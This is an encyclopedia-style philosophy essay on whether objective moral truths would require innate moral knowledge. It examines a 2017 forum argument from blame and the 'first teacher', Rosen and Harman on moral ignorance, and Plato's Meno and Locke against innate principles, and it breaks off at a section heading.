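# Whether objective morality would require innate moral knowledge

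## What "objective", "knowledge" and "innate" mean

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks whether anyone can know that some acts are right and others wrong, and how such knowledge could arise. One argument holds that if there are objective moral truths and people know some of them, that knowledge must ultimately be innate. According to this argument, teaching can't be the original source, because the teachers must have got their knowledge from somewhere too, and observation can't be the source because it shows only what people do, not what they ought to do. Philosophers dispute nearly every step. They also use "objective", "knowledge" and "innate" in such different senses that two of them can accept the conclusion and mean quite different things by it.

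### Objective moral truth

Moral realists think that moral claims are meant to state facts and that some of them are true. On their view, someone who says that a friend ought to keep a promise is trying to state a fact, just as she would be if she said that the friend's cat was black, and what she says is true if things are as she describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes these views as shared by realists. Non-cognitivists disagree because they think that moral claims express attitudes such as approval or disgust, rather than report facts. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to report facts but never do, much like claims about astrological forces.

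An objective moral truth does not depend on the beliefs or attitudes of any agent, so it could remain true even if every living person denied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) calls such facts stance-independent. In the strict sense, moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true in this way. Not everyone defines realism so strictly. Constructivists hold that moral truths reflect commitments people already have, worked out from a suitable point of view, such as an impartial spectator's, and some self-described realists regard this as a respectable way of defending their position. The argument for inborn knowledge depends on the strict definition, because people could discover commitments they already have by examining themselves.

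Realists of this strict sort still disagree about what a moral fact is, and the disagreement affects how anyone could discover one. Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, the kind that scientific methods can investigate. In a toy version, goodness is pleasure, so measuring the pleasure an act produces measures the good it does. Naturalists usually add that moral facts have effects. Many say, for example, that Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did. Non-naturalists believe instead in facts that are *sui generis* (of their own kind) and irreducibly normative, as *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* defines the position. "Normative" means concerned with what ought to be. On the usual understanding, these facts cause nothing, so no instrument could register the wrongness of a theft over and above the taking, the loss and the distress. A smaller group, the supernaturalists,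 identifies moral facts with divine ones, such as facts about God's will.

Whether a philosopher is a naturalist does not settle whether they think people learn morality from experience. Some naturalists believe that moral words mean the same as certain complicated descriptive expressions, and if they are right, a person could work out moral principles by analysing concepts, without observing anything. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that more fundamental natural facts entirely constitute the moral ones, but he calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks people know moral facts by intuition and by adjusting their principles and judgements to fit one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on naturalism reports "depressingly little agreement" about what makes a fact natural. The question of inborn knowledge depends most on whether moral facts can affect anybody, because if they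 cannot, perception is an unpromising model for learning about them.

### Knowledge and warrant

To know something, a person must believe it and it must be true, but true belief is not enough. Someone who decides by tossing a coin that capital punishment is wrong may be right, but she does not know it. Philosophers use the word "warrant" for whatever makes a true belief knowledge rather than a lucky guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* similarly treats moral knowledge as, roughly, justified true moral belief.

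Philosophers have long disputed what warrant is. Descartes required that a belief be beyond the slightest doubt, a standard that would rule out most of what people ordinarily claim to know. Others require only that it be beyond reasonable doubt. Reliabilists hold that a belief has warrant if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can defend it. The choice matters for inborn beliefs, because a person who has never had a reason for her conviction could have knowledge on a reliabilist account but may well lack it on an account that demands reasons.

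### What could be inborn

"Innate" is the most troublesome of the three words. In 2006, Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson counted 26 candidate definitions in the scientific and philosophical literature and judged only eight promising, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Those eight include appearing reliably at a particular stage of life, being typical of the species, and being a Darwinian adaptation. A trait can meet one definition without meeting the others, but researchers with evidence for one often assume another. For example, they infer from a trait's presence at birth that the environment cannot alter it. In questionnaire studies about birdsong, people called a song innate if it was fixed, typical, or useful to the bird, and scientists answered much as lay people did. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels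 found in 2013 that people were less willing to call a behaviour innate when it was morally unacceptable than when it was morally good, a bias that could distort judgments about whether morality is innate.

Several philosophers would drop the word "innate" from science, while others try to repair it. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, make innateness a matter of degree, measured by how far factors inside the organism at its origin cause a trait. For questions about knowledge, the useful contrast is between innate and learned. A belief can be universal without being innate. Stephen Stich's example is the belief that water quenches thirst, which everyone holds and everyone has learned. An innate belief also need not be present at birth, just as puberty is innate but begins years later. The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests that innate knowledge is knowledge that human nature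 determines will appear at some stage of childhood. On this understanding, innate knowledge comes from our own nature, and experience may trigger it or bring it to mind but does not supply it.

Even with the word pinned down, people who call morality innate may be talking about any of four things.

An innate moral *belief* would be a specific conviction, such as that it is wrong to hurt someone for no reason, that normally developing children come to hold without learning it.

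An innate moral *concept* would give a child much less. She could think of acts as wrong without knowing which acts are wrong. Innate concepts are an attractive idea because some concepts seem to go beyond anything the senses provide, and Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, lists good and bad among the possible examples. The best-known evidence concerns the simpler concept of a physical object. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman repeatedly showed infants a few months old a screen swinging through 180 degrees, until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then put a block in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it. In one version the block stopped the screen. In the other they secretly removed the block and the screen swung all the way over. The infants looked longer at this impossible swing, as if they expected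 the hidden block to still be there. The psychologist Susan Carey takes such results to show that the concept of an object is innate, since infants this young have had little chance to learn it by handling things. Even if she is right, a separate argument would be needed to show anything similar for good and bad.

An innate *capacity specific to morality* would be an inborn ability to acquire moral views, and it need not contain any belief. The usual model is Noam Chomsky's theory of language. He argues that children hear too little speech to account for the grammar they end up knowing, so they must bring a great deal to the task themselves. They bring a set of dispositions that guide learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) compares these dispositions to digestion, since people are born with a stomach that turns food into nutrients but not with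 the nutrients themselves.

Some *general capacities*, such as reasoning and learning by imitation, are also inborn. Even philosophers who think that all knowledge comes from experience accept this. If someone reasons her way to a moral truth, she has used an inborn ability, but it isn't useful to call the result innate, because the answer to an arithmetic problem would then be innate too.

### Why "a priori" does not mean "innate"

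The argument for inborn moral knowledge depends on distinguishing two easily confused theses about the sources of knowledge. The Innate Knowledge thesis holds that people know some truths in a given subject as part of their nature. The Intuition/Deduction thesis holds that people can know some truths in a given subject by intuition alone, and others by deducing them from those truths. Each thesis is about a particular subject, so a philosopher can accept either one for mathematics and reject it for morals.

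A person has an intuition in this sense when a claim seems true to them on reflection, without their inferring it from other claims. Hunches about what will happen, perceptions and memories are different. Someone who thinks about the number three can see that it is prime and that it is greater than two, and can then deduce that some prime number is greater than two. Moral rationalists think that basic moral truths can be known in a similar way, for example that breaking a promise is wrong, other things being equal. W. D. Ross and Michael Huemer are among those who believe in moral intuition. J. L. Mackie thought the idea of a faculty of moral intuition utterly implausible, and Huemer concedes that the realist must explain how true moral beliefs could be more than luck "given that I do not interact with moral properties".

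Philosophers call knowledge a priori when its justification is independent of experience, regardless of when the person acquired it. A mathematician who proves a new theorem has a priori knowledge of it, even though she wasn't born knowing it and needed years of schooling to understand the question. Conversely, something can be inborn without being knowledge. Humans seem to be built to feel fear when something looms towards them. This fear may be inborn, but it isn't knowledge, and a person can feel it at a shape on a cinema screen. An inborn *belief* wouldn't count as knowledge either until someone showed that it was both true and warranted, because calling it inborn only describes where it came from.

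Carruthers gives a reliabilist answer to this difficulty. He argues that innate beliefs count as knowledge if the process that made them innate tends to produce true beliefs, and he thinks natural selection can be such a process. His main example is everyday psychology, which includes generalisations such as that injury tends to cause pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rationalism raises a further problem. When someone sees a red table and believes that something is red, an experience sets off the belief through a reliable process. The same description applies when an experience triggers an innate belief, so the answer does not distinguish innate knowledge from knowledge gained by experience. The natural reply is that the sight of the table contains the information that something is red, whereas the trigger does not contain what the innate belief asserts. But nobody has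 made it very clear what it means for an experience to contain information in this sense.

Any innate knowledge is also a priori, because its warrant does not come from experience. But a priori knowledge need not be innate, as the theorem shows. Ruling out teaching and observation as sources of moral knowledge therefore establishes at most that such knowledge is a priori. Establishing that it is innate also requires ruling out reasoning.

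### Insects, wrasses and starlings

Psychologists who ask whether morality is innate are usually asking about a capacity. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Is Morality Innate?* that the evidence for such a capacity is unpersuasive, but his way of classifying the possibilities is useful. He counts a psychological trait as innate, roughly, if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to that trait, and he names the varieties after animals.

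"Buggy" traits are fixed. Many insects behave as if they were running a simple, unchanging program, and the human fear of looming objects may be one such trait. "Wrassey" traits have a few settings, and the environment selects between them. When the male that leads a harem of blue-headed wrasses dies, for example, the largest female turns into a male. Grammar would also be wrassey if Chomsky is right that children are born with the rule that prepositions go either before or after the noun, and learn which from the speech around them. "Starlingy" traits are open-ended but specialised. A starling can imitate the songs of many other birds, but this ability evolved for learning songs and is not a general talent for learning.

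Prinz contrasts these with two models of traits that are not innate. B. F. Skinner used rewards to train pigeons to play toy pianos, and the pigeons learned through a general-purpose mechanism, as people do when they learn to drive. In a flea circus, fleas appear to play catch with a tiny ball. The trainer coats the ball in a chemical that fleas instinctively dislike, so each flea that touches it flings it away towards another. The fleas are using a specialised, inborn system for something it did not evolve to do.

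Each model yields a prediction. If morality is buggy, all cultures should share robust moral rules. If it is wrassey, cultures should show a limited number of variants on the same schematic rules. If it is starlingy, non-moral learning mechanisms alone should not be able to explain how children pick up moral norms. Prinz is asking about moral *judgement*, which he ties to emotions such as guilt and anger. Good behaviour alone does not establish moral judgement, since bees die defending their colonies and nobody credits them with a moral sense.

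The varieties also differ in how useful they would be to a moral realist. A buggy morality could include inborn beliefs, which would still need warrant to count as knowledge. A wrassey morality could give a child opposed rules, with her society determining which she follows, but two contradictory rules cannot both be objectively true. A starling hatches with the ability to learn songs but without knowing the songs it will copy. If human morality is like that, even the strongest evidence for an innate moral capacity would not show that any moral knowledge is innate.

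### Where moral knowledge might come from

Moral knowledge could come from teaching, experience, reasoning or inborn endowment, or from several of these together. A child might learn from her parents that cruelty is wrong, see for herself what cruelty does, and later reason that the rule covers animals. Unlike the other three sources, teaching spreads knowledge that somebody must first have got in another way. A religious believer may add divine revelation, an insight that comes from neither reason nor the senses.

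Moral truths could also exist without anyone knowing them, since moral realism does not imply that anyone does. For some questions about value, people might be able to describe the possible answers but never tell which is correct. Other truths about value might be beyond anything people are able to think. A philosopher who agrees that neither teaching nor experience could yield moral knowledge can therefore conclude that people have none. Hume reasoned this way about causation. He held that experience cannot supply knowledge of it, so people do not know it and merely presuppose it out of habit. The argument for innate moral knowledge thus needs two premises in addition to its claims about teaching and experience, namely that there are objective moral truths and that people know some of them.

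## The argument from blame and the first teacher

One argument for innate moral knowledge starts from blame. A user called A Christian Philosophy posted it on The Philosophy Forum, an online discussion site, in a November 2017 thread titled *If objective morality exists, then its knowledge must be innate*. The post is short and informal, but professional philosophers have defended something close to its main idea, that people can't be bad without knowing what badness is.

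### The argument as posted

The post opens with a joke, which another member later traced to the writer Annie Dillard. A peasant asks a priest whether he would have gone to hell if he had never heard of God. The priest says no, not if he honestly did not know. The peasant asks, "Then why did you tell me?"

The author then argues that good and evil depend on intention. A driver who accidentally kills someone who jumps in front of the car has done nothing morally bad, and deserves no praise if the victim turns out to be a terrorist. Courts also punish attempted murder more severely than accidental killing. The author says nobody can intend what they do not know, so good and evil cannot exist without knowledge of them. He finds it absurd that people got this knowledge from a teacher, asking "who was the first teacher" and why that teacher would tell us. He concludes that if morality is objective,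 knowledge of it must be innate.

The peasant's question adds little to the argument, which depends on the claims about intention and about the first teacher. Someone who had discovered that killing is wrong would have a good reason to tell others, even if knowing it exposed them to blame, because telling them might save the people they would otherwise have killed.

Other members disputed both claims. One, creativesoul, objected that a person can have evil intentions without knowing that they are evil. The author replied that he could not intend to draw a quasar if he did not know what a quasar was, though he might draw one by accident while scribbling.

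Hanover asked why people can't learn that killing is wrong through experience and reason, just as they learn that there are rocks. The author asked what observable feature separates wrong acts from right ones. Another member, Sam26, proposed harm, arguing that if someone cuts off a man's arm without good reason, anyone can see the arm on the ground and hear the screams. The author answered that cutting off an attacker's arm in self-defence would produce the same sights and sounds. Sam26 agreed that the difference lay in whether there was a good reason, but the author asked how experience could show which reasons are good. In December he restated his argument to include this point, borrowing Hume's observation that claims about what ought to be do not follow from claims about what is.

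The most damaging objection came in January 2018, when BlueBanana pointed out that the same reasoning would show that nobody was ever taught anything, and asked who the first teacher of geography was. A Christian Philosophy replied that people can observe most things and then teach them to others who have not. Morality is different, he said, because people observe only acts, which they then judge to be good or bad, and "this judgement presupposes a moral knowledge". BlueBanana suggested that people might observe moral values directly. A Christian Philosophy said he was open to suggestions about how.

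The author also narrowed what he took to be innate. When gurugeorge said that children absorb moral rules that their societies have tested and selected over generations, the author replied by distinguishing rules from principles. He held that rules against killing or lying depend on the situation, but that people derive them from innate principles, such as "do good and avoid evil" and the equal value of all human beings. Moral codes can then differ even if the innate principles are the same. However, "do good and avoid evil" doesn't specify which acts are good. The principle that all human beings have equal value is more specific, but many societies have denied it, which makes it harder to claim that everyone is born knowing it.

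Sam26 asked how anyone could tell that a piece of knowledge was innate. The author answered that we can look within for principles that are impossible to doubt, such as 1 + 1 = 2. But this test identifies a priori knowledge at most, which need not be innate. A person who learned to count at school may find a sum impossible to doubt because she understands it.

### The argument rebuilt

As posted, the argument is not valid, because knowledge that nobody taught could still have come from experience or reasoning. A valid version has to eliminate every source except the inborn one:

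1. People know some objective moral truths.
2. This knowledge comes originally from teaching, from experience, from reasoning, from some mixture of these, or from moral knowledge that people have by nature.
3. It does not come originally from teaching.
4. It does not come from experience.
5. It does not come from reasoning.
6. It does not come from any mixture of the three.
7. So people have some moral knowledge by nature.

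In the original post, the author argues only for the third step. He added the fourth during the discussion, and a later section considers whether people can observe moral truths. He never defended the fifth, although he relied on reasoning himself when he said that people deduce the Golden Rule from more basic principles. He could reply that every deduction needs a starting point. Moral rationalists accept this but say that people can grasp the starting points by reflecting on them, so he would have to show that this is impossible.

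The sixth step is easy to overlook. Observation and reasoning might be enough together even if neither is enough alone. For example, someone might see what a beating does to a child and then reason about whether anything could justify it.

The second step raises a difficulty especially for Christians. If God told the first human beings what was right, then moral knowledge did come from teaching, and the first teacher didn't need a teacher. In the first reply to the post, Wayfarer made the related suggestion that, on one Christian view, people can choose what is truly good only after receiving instruction. The author replied that the good in Christianity is the same good discussed by Socrates, Plato, Aristotle and Confucius, who all lived before Christ.

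He tries to derive the first step from his claims about blame. If there is no good or evil without knowledge of them, he reasons, then objective morality requires that people have this knowledge. But the meaning of "morality" changes from the goodness or badness of people and their intentions in the early steps to truths about right and wrong in the conclusion. In his notes for a paper, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), the philosopher Gideon Rosen distinguishes whether an act was wrong from whether the person who did it is to blame. Someone who doubts that anyone is ever to blame can still believe that much of what people do is wrong. If nobody knew any moral truths, perhaps nobody would deserve blame for torture, but torture could still be objectively wrong.

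The argument from blame to moral knowledge therefore also requires the premise that some people really are to blame for what they do. If they are, and if blame requires moral knowledge, then some people have moral knowledge. Few people would deny that some wrongdoers deserve blame, but the claim that blame requires moral knowledge is much more contentious.

### Whether blame requires moral knowledge

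The quasar example conflates two kinds of intention. Someone who sets out to draw a quasar must know what a quasar is. But suppose someone copies a bright dot from a photograph of the night sky, believing it to be a star. She intends to draw that dot, and the dot is a quasar. Similarly, a thief who intends to take a widow's savings intends an act that is wrong, whether or not he thinks of it as wrong. He would need the concept of wrongness only if he intended the act *as* wrong, and few wrongdoers do. The author told another member that people usually do evil as a means to something else they want, such as money or relief from hatred.

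A better reason for thinking that blame requires moral knowledge is that ignorance often excuses people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates this with John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch through no fault of his own, he seems blameless. Philosophers disagree about whether he would have an excuse if he knew that pressing it would hurt Mary but did not believe that hurting her was wrong.

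Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) argues that a person who acts from ignorance is culpable only if he is culpable for the ignorance, and that this holds for moral as well as factual ignorance. His best-known example is an ancient slaveholder. Slaves in that society were captives from battle, and slavery had nothing to do with race or beliefs about inferior peoples. Everyone knew that it was a terrible misfortune that could happen to anyone. The slaveholder could therefore know all the non-moral facts and still think slavery permissible. Nobody had ever suggested to him that it was wrong, and he thought about morality as much as an ordinary person does. Rosen concludes that the slaveholder did wrong but is not to blame.

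Michael Zimmerman published an argument in 1997 that implies that such excuses are very common, and Rosen developed his own version in *Skepticism about moral responsibility* (2004). A person who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. She cannot choose her beliefs at will, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as ignoring a warning sign. If she didn't realise at the time that ignoring the sign was wrong, she is to blame for that only if she is to blame for not realising it, and the same reasoning applies to that earlier ignorance. She is therefore to blame only if the chain leads back to an akratic act, which is one she did while believing that, all things considered, she should not do it. Since it is very hard to tell whether the chain includes such an act, Rosen thinks that ordinary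 confidence in blaming people is mostly misplaced.

This reasoning supports the claim that blame requires moral awareness, but it undermines the claim that people are often to blame. Rosen infers that the slaveholder was blameless, not that he must have known slavery was wrong. A Christian Philosophy draws the opposite conclusion, that unjust people must know they are unjust, because otherwise they would only have made an honest mistake. But some of them may have made an honest mistake, and to rule this out he needs independent evidence about what they knew. Sam26 accused him of arguing in a circle because he provided none.

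Even Rosen's view does not strictly require *knowledge*. He describes a man, Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he doesn't know that the powder is arsenic. He only believes it, correctly, but he is no less to blame. If blame doesn't require knowledge of the facts, only belief, the same is presumably true of right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman and some others go further and hold that a person can be blameworthy for an innocent act if she believes it is wrong. A person could get a moral belief from her parents without any warrant for it, so the existence of blame would not show that anyone has moral knowledge, let alone that it is innate.

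Elizabeth Harman denies that blame requires even a belief that the act is wrong. Harman (2011) points out in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that even ignorance of ordinary facts does not always excuse. Alice spoons a white powder into Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. She does not know that it is cyanide, but she is plainly to blame for poisoning him. At best, then, only false belief excuses, and someone who is unsure whether an act is wrong may be to blame for doing it. Harman also takes up Michelle Moody-Adams's observation that people often fail to see the wrongness of practices that benefit them because they don't want to see it.

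Harman disagrees with Rosen mainly about people who are sincerely mistaken and have not avoided the truth. One of her examples is a man from a Mafia family who believes he owes deep loyalty to the family business and has no duties to anyone else. He kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. Harman thinks he is to blame. She proposes that people have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions, and suggests explaining blame as a response to people who don't care enough about what in fact matters morally. The killer knows the shopkeeper will die and doesn't care enough about it, and he can be guilty of that without thinking that the killing is wrong.

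One objection to Harman's view is that people do not choose their families. She accepts that someone like the Mafia killer has had the bad luck to become, in some respects, a morally bad person. Readers who find it unfair to blame people for bad luck will side with Rosen, but they must then excuse many people who seem obviously guilty. Harman's later paper, *Ethics Is Hard* (2019), lists Susan Wolf and Sarah Buss among those who have made or suggested the claim that moral ignorance excuses. The dispute depends largely on judgements about particular cases and remains unsettled. On Harman's view people can be to blame without moral knowledge, and on Rosen's view people without moral awareness may simply be blameless, so neither gives much support to the argument for inborn knowledge.

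### What the first teacher shows

The argument about the first teacher does establish that if people have moral knowledge, some of it must have begun with someone who did not get it from another person. But the same is true of mathematics and medicine. The first person to prove a theorem worked it out, and the first person to discover that a plant relieved pain tried it or watched someone else try it, so neither was born with the knowledge.

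The author concedes this in his reply to BlueBanana, where he says that teaching works for other subjects because somebody can first observe the facts. His case against a human discoverer of morality therefore depends entirely on his claim that nobody can observe moral truths, and on a claim he doesn't make, that nobody can reason their way to them. If he had both claims, he wouldn't need the first-teacher argument. Plato asked whether anyone can teach virtue, but even if nobody can, that leaves open how people come to have it.

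The member bioazer raised a different problem. He said it would be odd to deny that people teach their children language just because someone must have invented it. A language develops gradually, as each generation learns from the last and slightly changes what it learns, so there need not have been a first English speaker who taught everyone else. Moral codes could develop in the same way. The author's replies to bioazer dealt with empathy and survival and did not address the comparison.

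Bioazer's comparison explains how moral codes could arise without a founder, but it does not explain moral knowledge. On the realist's view, a moral code, unlike a language, can be false, and a society could hand down a false one for centuries. If a code that grew up gradually contains knowledge, something must have connected it to the truth. Gurugeorge's suggestion that societies keep the rules that serve them well might supply this connection, but only if serving a society well is a sign of being right. Slavery casts doubt on that, since it served slave-owning societies well enough for a long time.

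### Accessible or inborn

The argument from blame probably appeals to fairness, since it seems unfair to condemn people for breaking a rule they had no way of discovering. A much older religious version appears in Romans 2:14–15, where Paul writes that Gentiles, who do not have the Law of Moses, sometimes do by nature what it requires. In doing so, he says, they show that its requirements are written on their hearts, and their conscience accuses or excuses them. This helps explain how God can justly judge people who never received the law.

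Fair blame requires at most that moral truth be *accessible*, meaning that the people blamed could have discovered it. This is a much weaker requirement than innate knowledge. Anyone who can see the sky can discover that the moon waxes and wanes, but nobody is born knowing it. Paul's phrase doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't say when the law was written on people's hearts. Some readers think he meant Christian converts, because the prophet Jeremiah had promised that God would one day write his law on his people's hearts. On that reading, the knowledge would come long after birth.

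Suppose a man grows up among raiders. Everyone he respects has told him that strangers' property belongs to whoever can take it, and that killing a stranger who resists is brave. At nineteen he takes a village's winter grain and kills the man guarding it. He knows that the guard wanted to live and that the villagers will go hungry, but he thinks the raid is right. He intentionally does something wrong without intending to do wrong.

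Rosen would say that the raid was wrong but that the raider is not to blame for it, as long as his beliefs did not result from his own carelessness. Harman would blame him. One of her own examples is very similar, with a member of a tribe who has never heard of any other moral view killing a rival to assert his group's dominance. William FitzPatrick, who replied to Rosen in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, takes a position between theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people are to blame for moral ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to do better, given their abilities and the opportunities their society offered, but vices such as arrogance or laziness stopped them.

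On FitzPatrick's test, whether the raider is to blame depends on what he has experienced and how he responded to it. Perhaps he has heard captives beg for their families, or was furious at the injustice when other raiders robbed his own people. He might then have asked himself what made his own raids any different. If he brushed the question aside out of contempt for strangers, FitzPatrick could blame him. Neil Levy objects that a person who sees nothing wrong with his outlook has no reason, from his own point of view, to re-examine it, so it is not reasonable to expect him to do so. This objection is strong if the raider has never had any doubt, but weaker if his anger at being robbed has already given him a reason to question his outlook.

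The raider can resent losing his grain without believing that robbery in general is wrong, so his anger doesn't show that he has innate moral knowledge. A Christian Philosophy, who claimed that everyone seeks justice for themselves, could say that the raider already knows robbery is wrong. Sam26 objected that the claim that everyone seeks justice for themselves could not be tested, because whatever people did to themselves, A Christian Philosophy could say that they had thought it just or had expected to gain by it.

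If the raider could have learned better by listening to captives and comparing their case with his own, then the moral truth was accessible to him. He would have used his ability to reason and perhaps an inborn tendency to sympathise, but no inborn moral belief. A defender of innate knowledge might reply that the comparison moves the raider only if he already knows that strangers matter. The defender would then have to show that the raider couldn't have learned this from experience or reflection, which his guilt does not show.

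Inborn knowledge would not guarantee that blame is fair either. Suppose the raider was born knowing that killing strangers for their grain is wrong, but could become aware of this only if someone showed him as a child how to be kind to outsiders, and nobody did. He could not have used that knowledge, so blaming him would be no fairer than if he had been born without it.

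## Plato, Leibniz and Locke on whether moral principles are inborn

Plato used geometry to argue, in the fourth century BC, that knowledge must be inborn if nobody could have taught it. Around 1700 the English philosopher John Locke attacked the idea of inborn principles, including moral ones, and the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defended it against him. Of the three views, Locke's is the most difficult for anyone who infers inborn knowledge from objective morality, because he thought moral truths were as certain as theorems but denied that anyone is born knowing them.

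### The slave boy and the square

In Plato's *Meno*, a visitor named Meno asks Socrates whether people acquire virtue by teaching, by nature or in some other way. Socrates replies that he does not know what virtue is, which leads to a puzzle about how anyone can look for an answer. Someone who already knows the answer has no need to look for it, while someone who doesn't know it will not recognise it when she finds it. Socrates calls this a sophistical argument that would only make people lazy. His solution is that learning is recollection. He says the soul learned everything before birth and forgot it on entering the body, so a person who inquires both knows the answer and does not know it.

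To demonstrate this, Socrates questions a slave boy who grew up in Meno's house and has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of 2 feet, which has an area of 4 square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says they would be twice as long, but sides of 4 feet give an area of 16 square feet, not 8. The boy then tries 3 feet, which gives 9, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates thinks this is progress, because the boy now has a reason to look for the answer.

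Socrates next puts four of the original squares together to make one large square, and draws a diagonal across each so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves, each with an area of 2, so its area is 8. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. McGill University's *Plato's Meno* gives this length as 2√2 feet, or about 2.83, and identifies the result as a special case of Pythagoras's theorem. No fraction expresses the length exactly, so the boy had to see it in the drawing and could not have found it by trying more numbers.

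Socrates says that all the answers were the boy's own. Since nobody taught the boy geometry in this life, Socrates argues, he must have had the knowledge before he was born, and from this Socrates infers that the soul is immortal. He then admits that he isn't confident of everything he has said, but he would fight for the claim that people are better off believing that they ought to inquire.

The demonstration shows that someone can come to understand a truth without accepting it on anyone's authority. Socrates guides the boy heavily, introducing the diagonals himself while the boy mostly agrees, but the boy can check each step by counting. The inference to recollection is much weaker. Before reaching the right answer, the boy gave two wrong ones, also without being taught them. If answering without a teacher showed that the answer was already in his soul, his soul would contain false geometry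 as well as true. Plato could reply that only the true answer survives checking, but then the boy gets his knowledge from the checking, which he does during the conversation with the drawing in front of him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rationalism says that intuition and deduction explain the boy's success at least as well as recollection does. It adds that recollection doesn't explain how his soul first learned the theorem. A Christian Philosophy's question about the first teacher therefore also applies to an earlier life. Leibniz's *New Essays on Human Understanding* similarly argues that if the soul brought its knowledge from an earlier state, that knowledge was either innate in that state or came from a still earlier one, and so on forever.

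In Plato's *Meno*, the doctrine of recollection is supposed to cover virtue, since the soul has learned everything, but the only evidence Socrates offers for it is geometrical. Meno's slave boy solves a geometry problem by counting half-squares, a method that would not help him answer a moral question, such as whether Meno is entitled to own him.

When the conversation returns to virtue, Socrates argues that if virtue is knowledge, people can be taught it, or reminded of it, and he doesn't mind which word Meno prefers. He denies that good people are good by nature. If they were, there would be experts who could pick out the good children, and the city would guard them in the citadel like gold until they grew up. But if virtue can be taught, it ought to have teachers, and he has never managed to find any. At the end he suggests that virtue is a gift from the gods, but warns that he and Meno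 won't know for certain until they have found out what virtue is. The dialogue therefore contains Plato's best-known argument for inborn knowledge, but never establishes that moral knowledge is inborn.

### Locke's case against inborn moral rules

In *No Innate Practical Principles*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke argues that no moral rule is innate. His opponents held that God had written certain principles on every human mind, and argued for this by claiming that everyone accepts them. Locke thinks that even a logical principle such as "What is, is" lacks universal acceptance, because young children have never considered it. Moral rules are even less widely accepted, he argues, because many adults reject them.

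The most promising example of an inborn moral principle is that people should keep their agreements, since even thieves keep their word to one another. Locke answers that thieves do this only because the gang would otherwise fall apart. A highwayman who deals fairly with his partners and then robs or kills the next honest man he meets has not accepted justice as a principle. Locke rejects the suggestion that the highwayman still accepts it in his thoughts, because people's actions are the best evidence of what they think, and because it would be odd for nature to supply rules of conduct that had no effect on conduct.

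Locke also points out that people do terrible things without remorse, as soldiers do when they sack a town. He repeats some lurid stories from travel books, but his best example doesn't depend on them. The Greeks and Romans openly left unwanted infants outdoors to die. Locke anticipates the objection that people often break rules they know. He accepts that someone may do so in secret or out of weakness, but he finds it incredible that a whole society would publicly permit something that each of its members knows for certain to be wrong.

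Locke's argument from the custom of abandoning infants depends on a demanding idea of inborn moral knowledge. He thinks that nobody can understand duty without the idea of a law, or law without the idea of a lawmaker who rewards and punishes. Anyone born knowing her duty would therefore be born knowing that God will punish her for neglecting it, so she could hardly neglect it cheerfully. If inborn knowledge can be faint or buried, the custom is much weaker evidence against it.

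Locke also argues that people can reasonably demand a reason for any moral rule. Nobody sensible asks why the same thing cannot both be and not be, but someone hearing for the first time that she should treat others as she would like to be treated could ask why, and whoever proposed the rule would have to give her an answer. People also give different reasons for the same rule. Asked why we should keep our promises, a Christian will say that God requires it, a follower of Thomas Hobbes that the state will punish us if we don't, and an ancient philosopher that breaking them is beneath human dignity. Locke concludes that moral rules follow from something more basic and so cannot be innate.

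At most, this shows that the rules Locke considers are not basic. The principles they follow from might still be inborn, as *A Christian Philosophy* claimed when it distinguished rules from principles. But then it is fair to ask for a list of them. Locke found a list in the work of Lord Herbert of Cherbury, an earlier English philosopher, and it included the principle that virtue joined with piety is the best worship of God. If "virtue" means whatever a country praises, Locke says, the principle is false. If it means obeying God's commands, the principle only says that God is pleased when people obey him, and a person could know that without knowing any of his commands. Similarly, a person could know the principle "do good and avoid evil" without knowing which actions are good or evil.

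Locke also explains why people might think a principle is inborn when it isn't. Adults teach children moral and religious doctrines before the children are old enough to remember being taught, sometimes on no better basis than "the superstition of a nurse, or the authority of an old woman". When the children grow up, they find these beliefs already in their minds, see that everyone around them respects the same beliefs, and conclude that God or nature put them there. Conscience cannot show that a principle is inborn, because it is only a person's opinion of his own actions, and people act on opposite principles with equally clear consciences. Locke's account poses a serious difficulty for A Christian Philosophy's suggestion that we can identify innate principles by looking within for what we cannot doubt, since a woman may be unable to doubt a principle simply because her parents taught it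 to her when she was three.

Locke's most famous objection concerns innate truths of every kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes it from the preceding chapter of the *Essay*. Locke sees no sense in saying that a truth is in a small child's mind if she has never been aware of it. If "innate" only means that she is *able* to come to know it, then every truth that anyone ever learns is innate, and defenders of innate knowledge are claiming only that people can learn things, which nobody has ever denied.

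### Certain but not inborn

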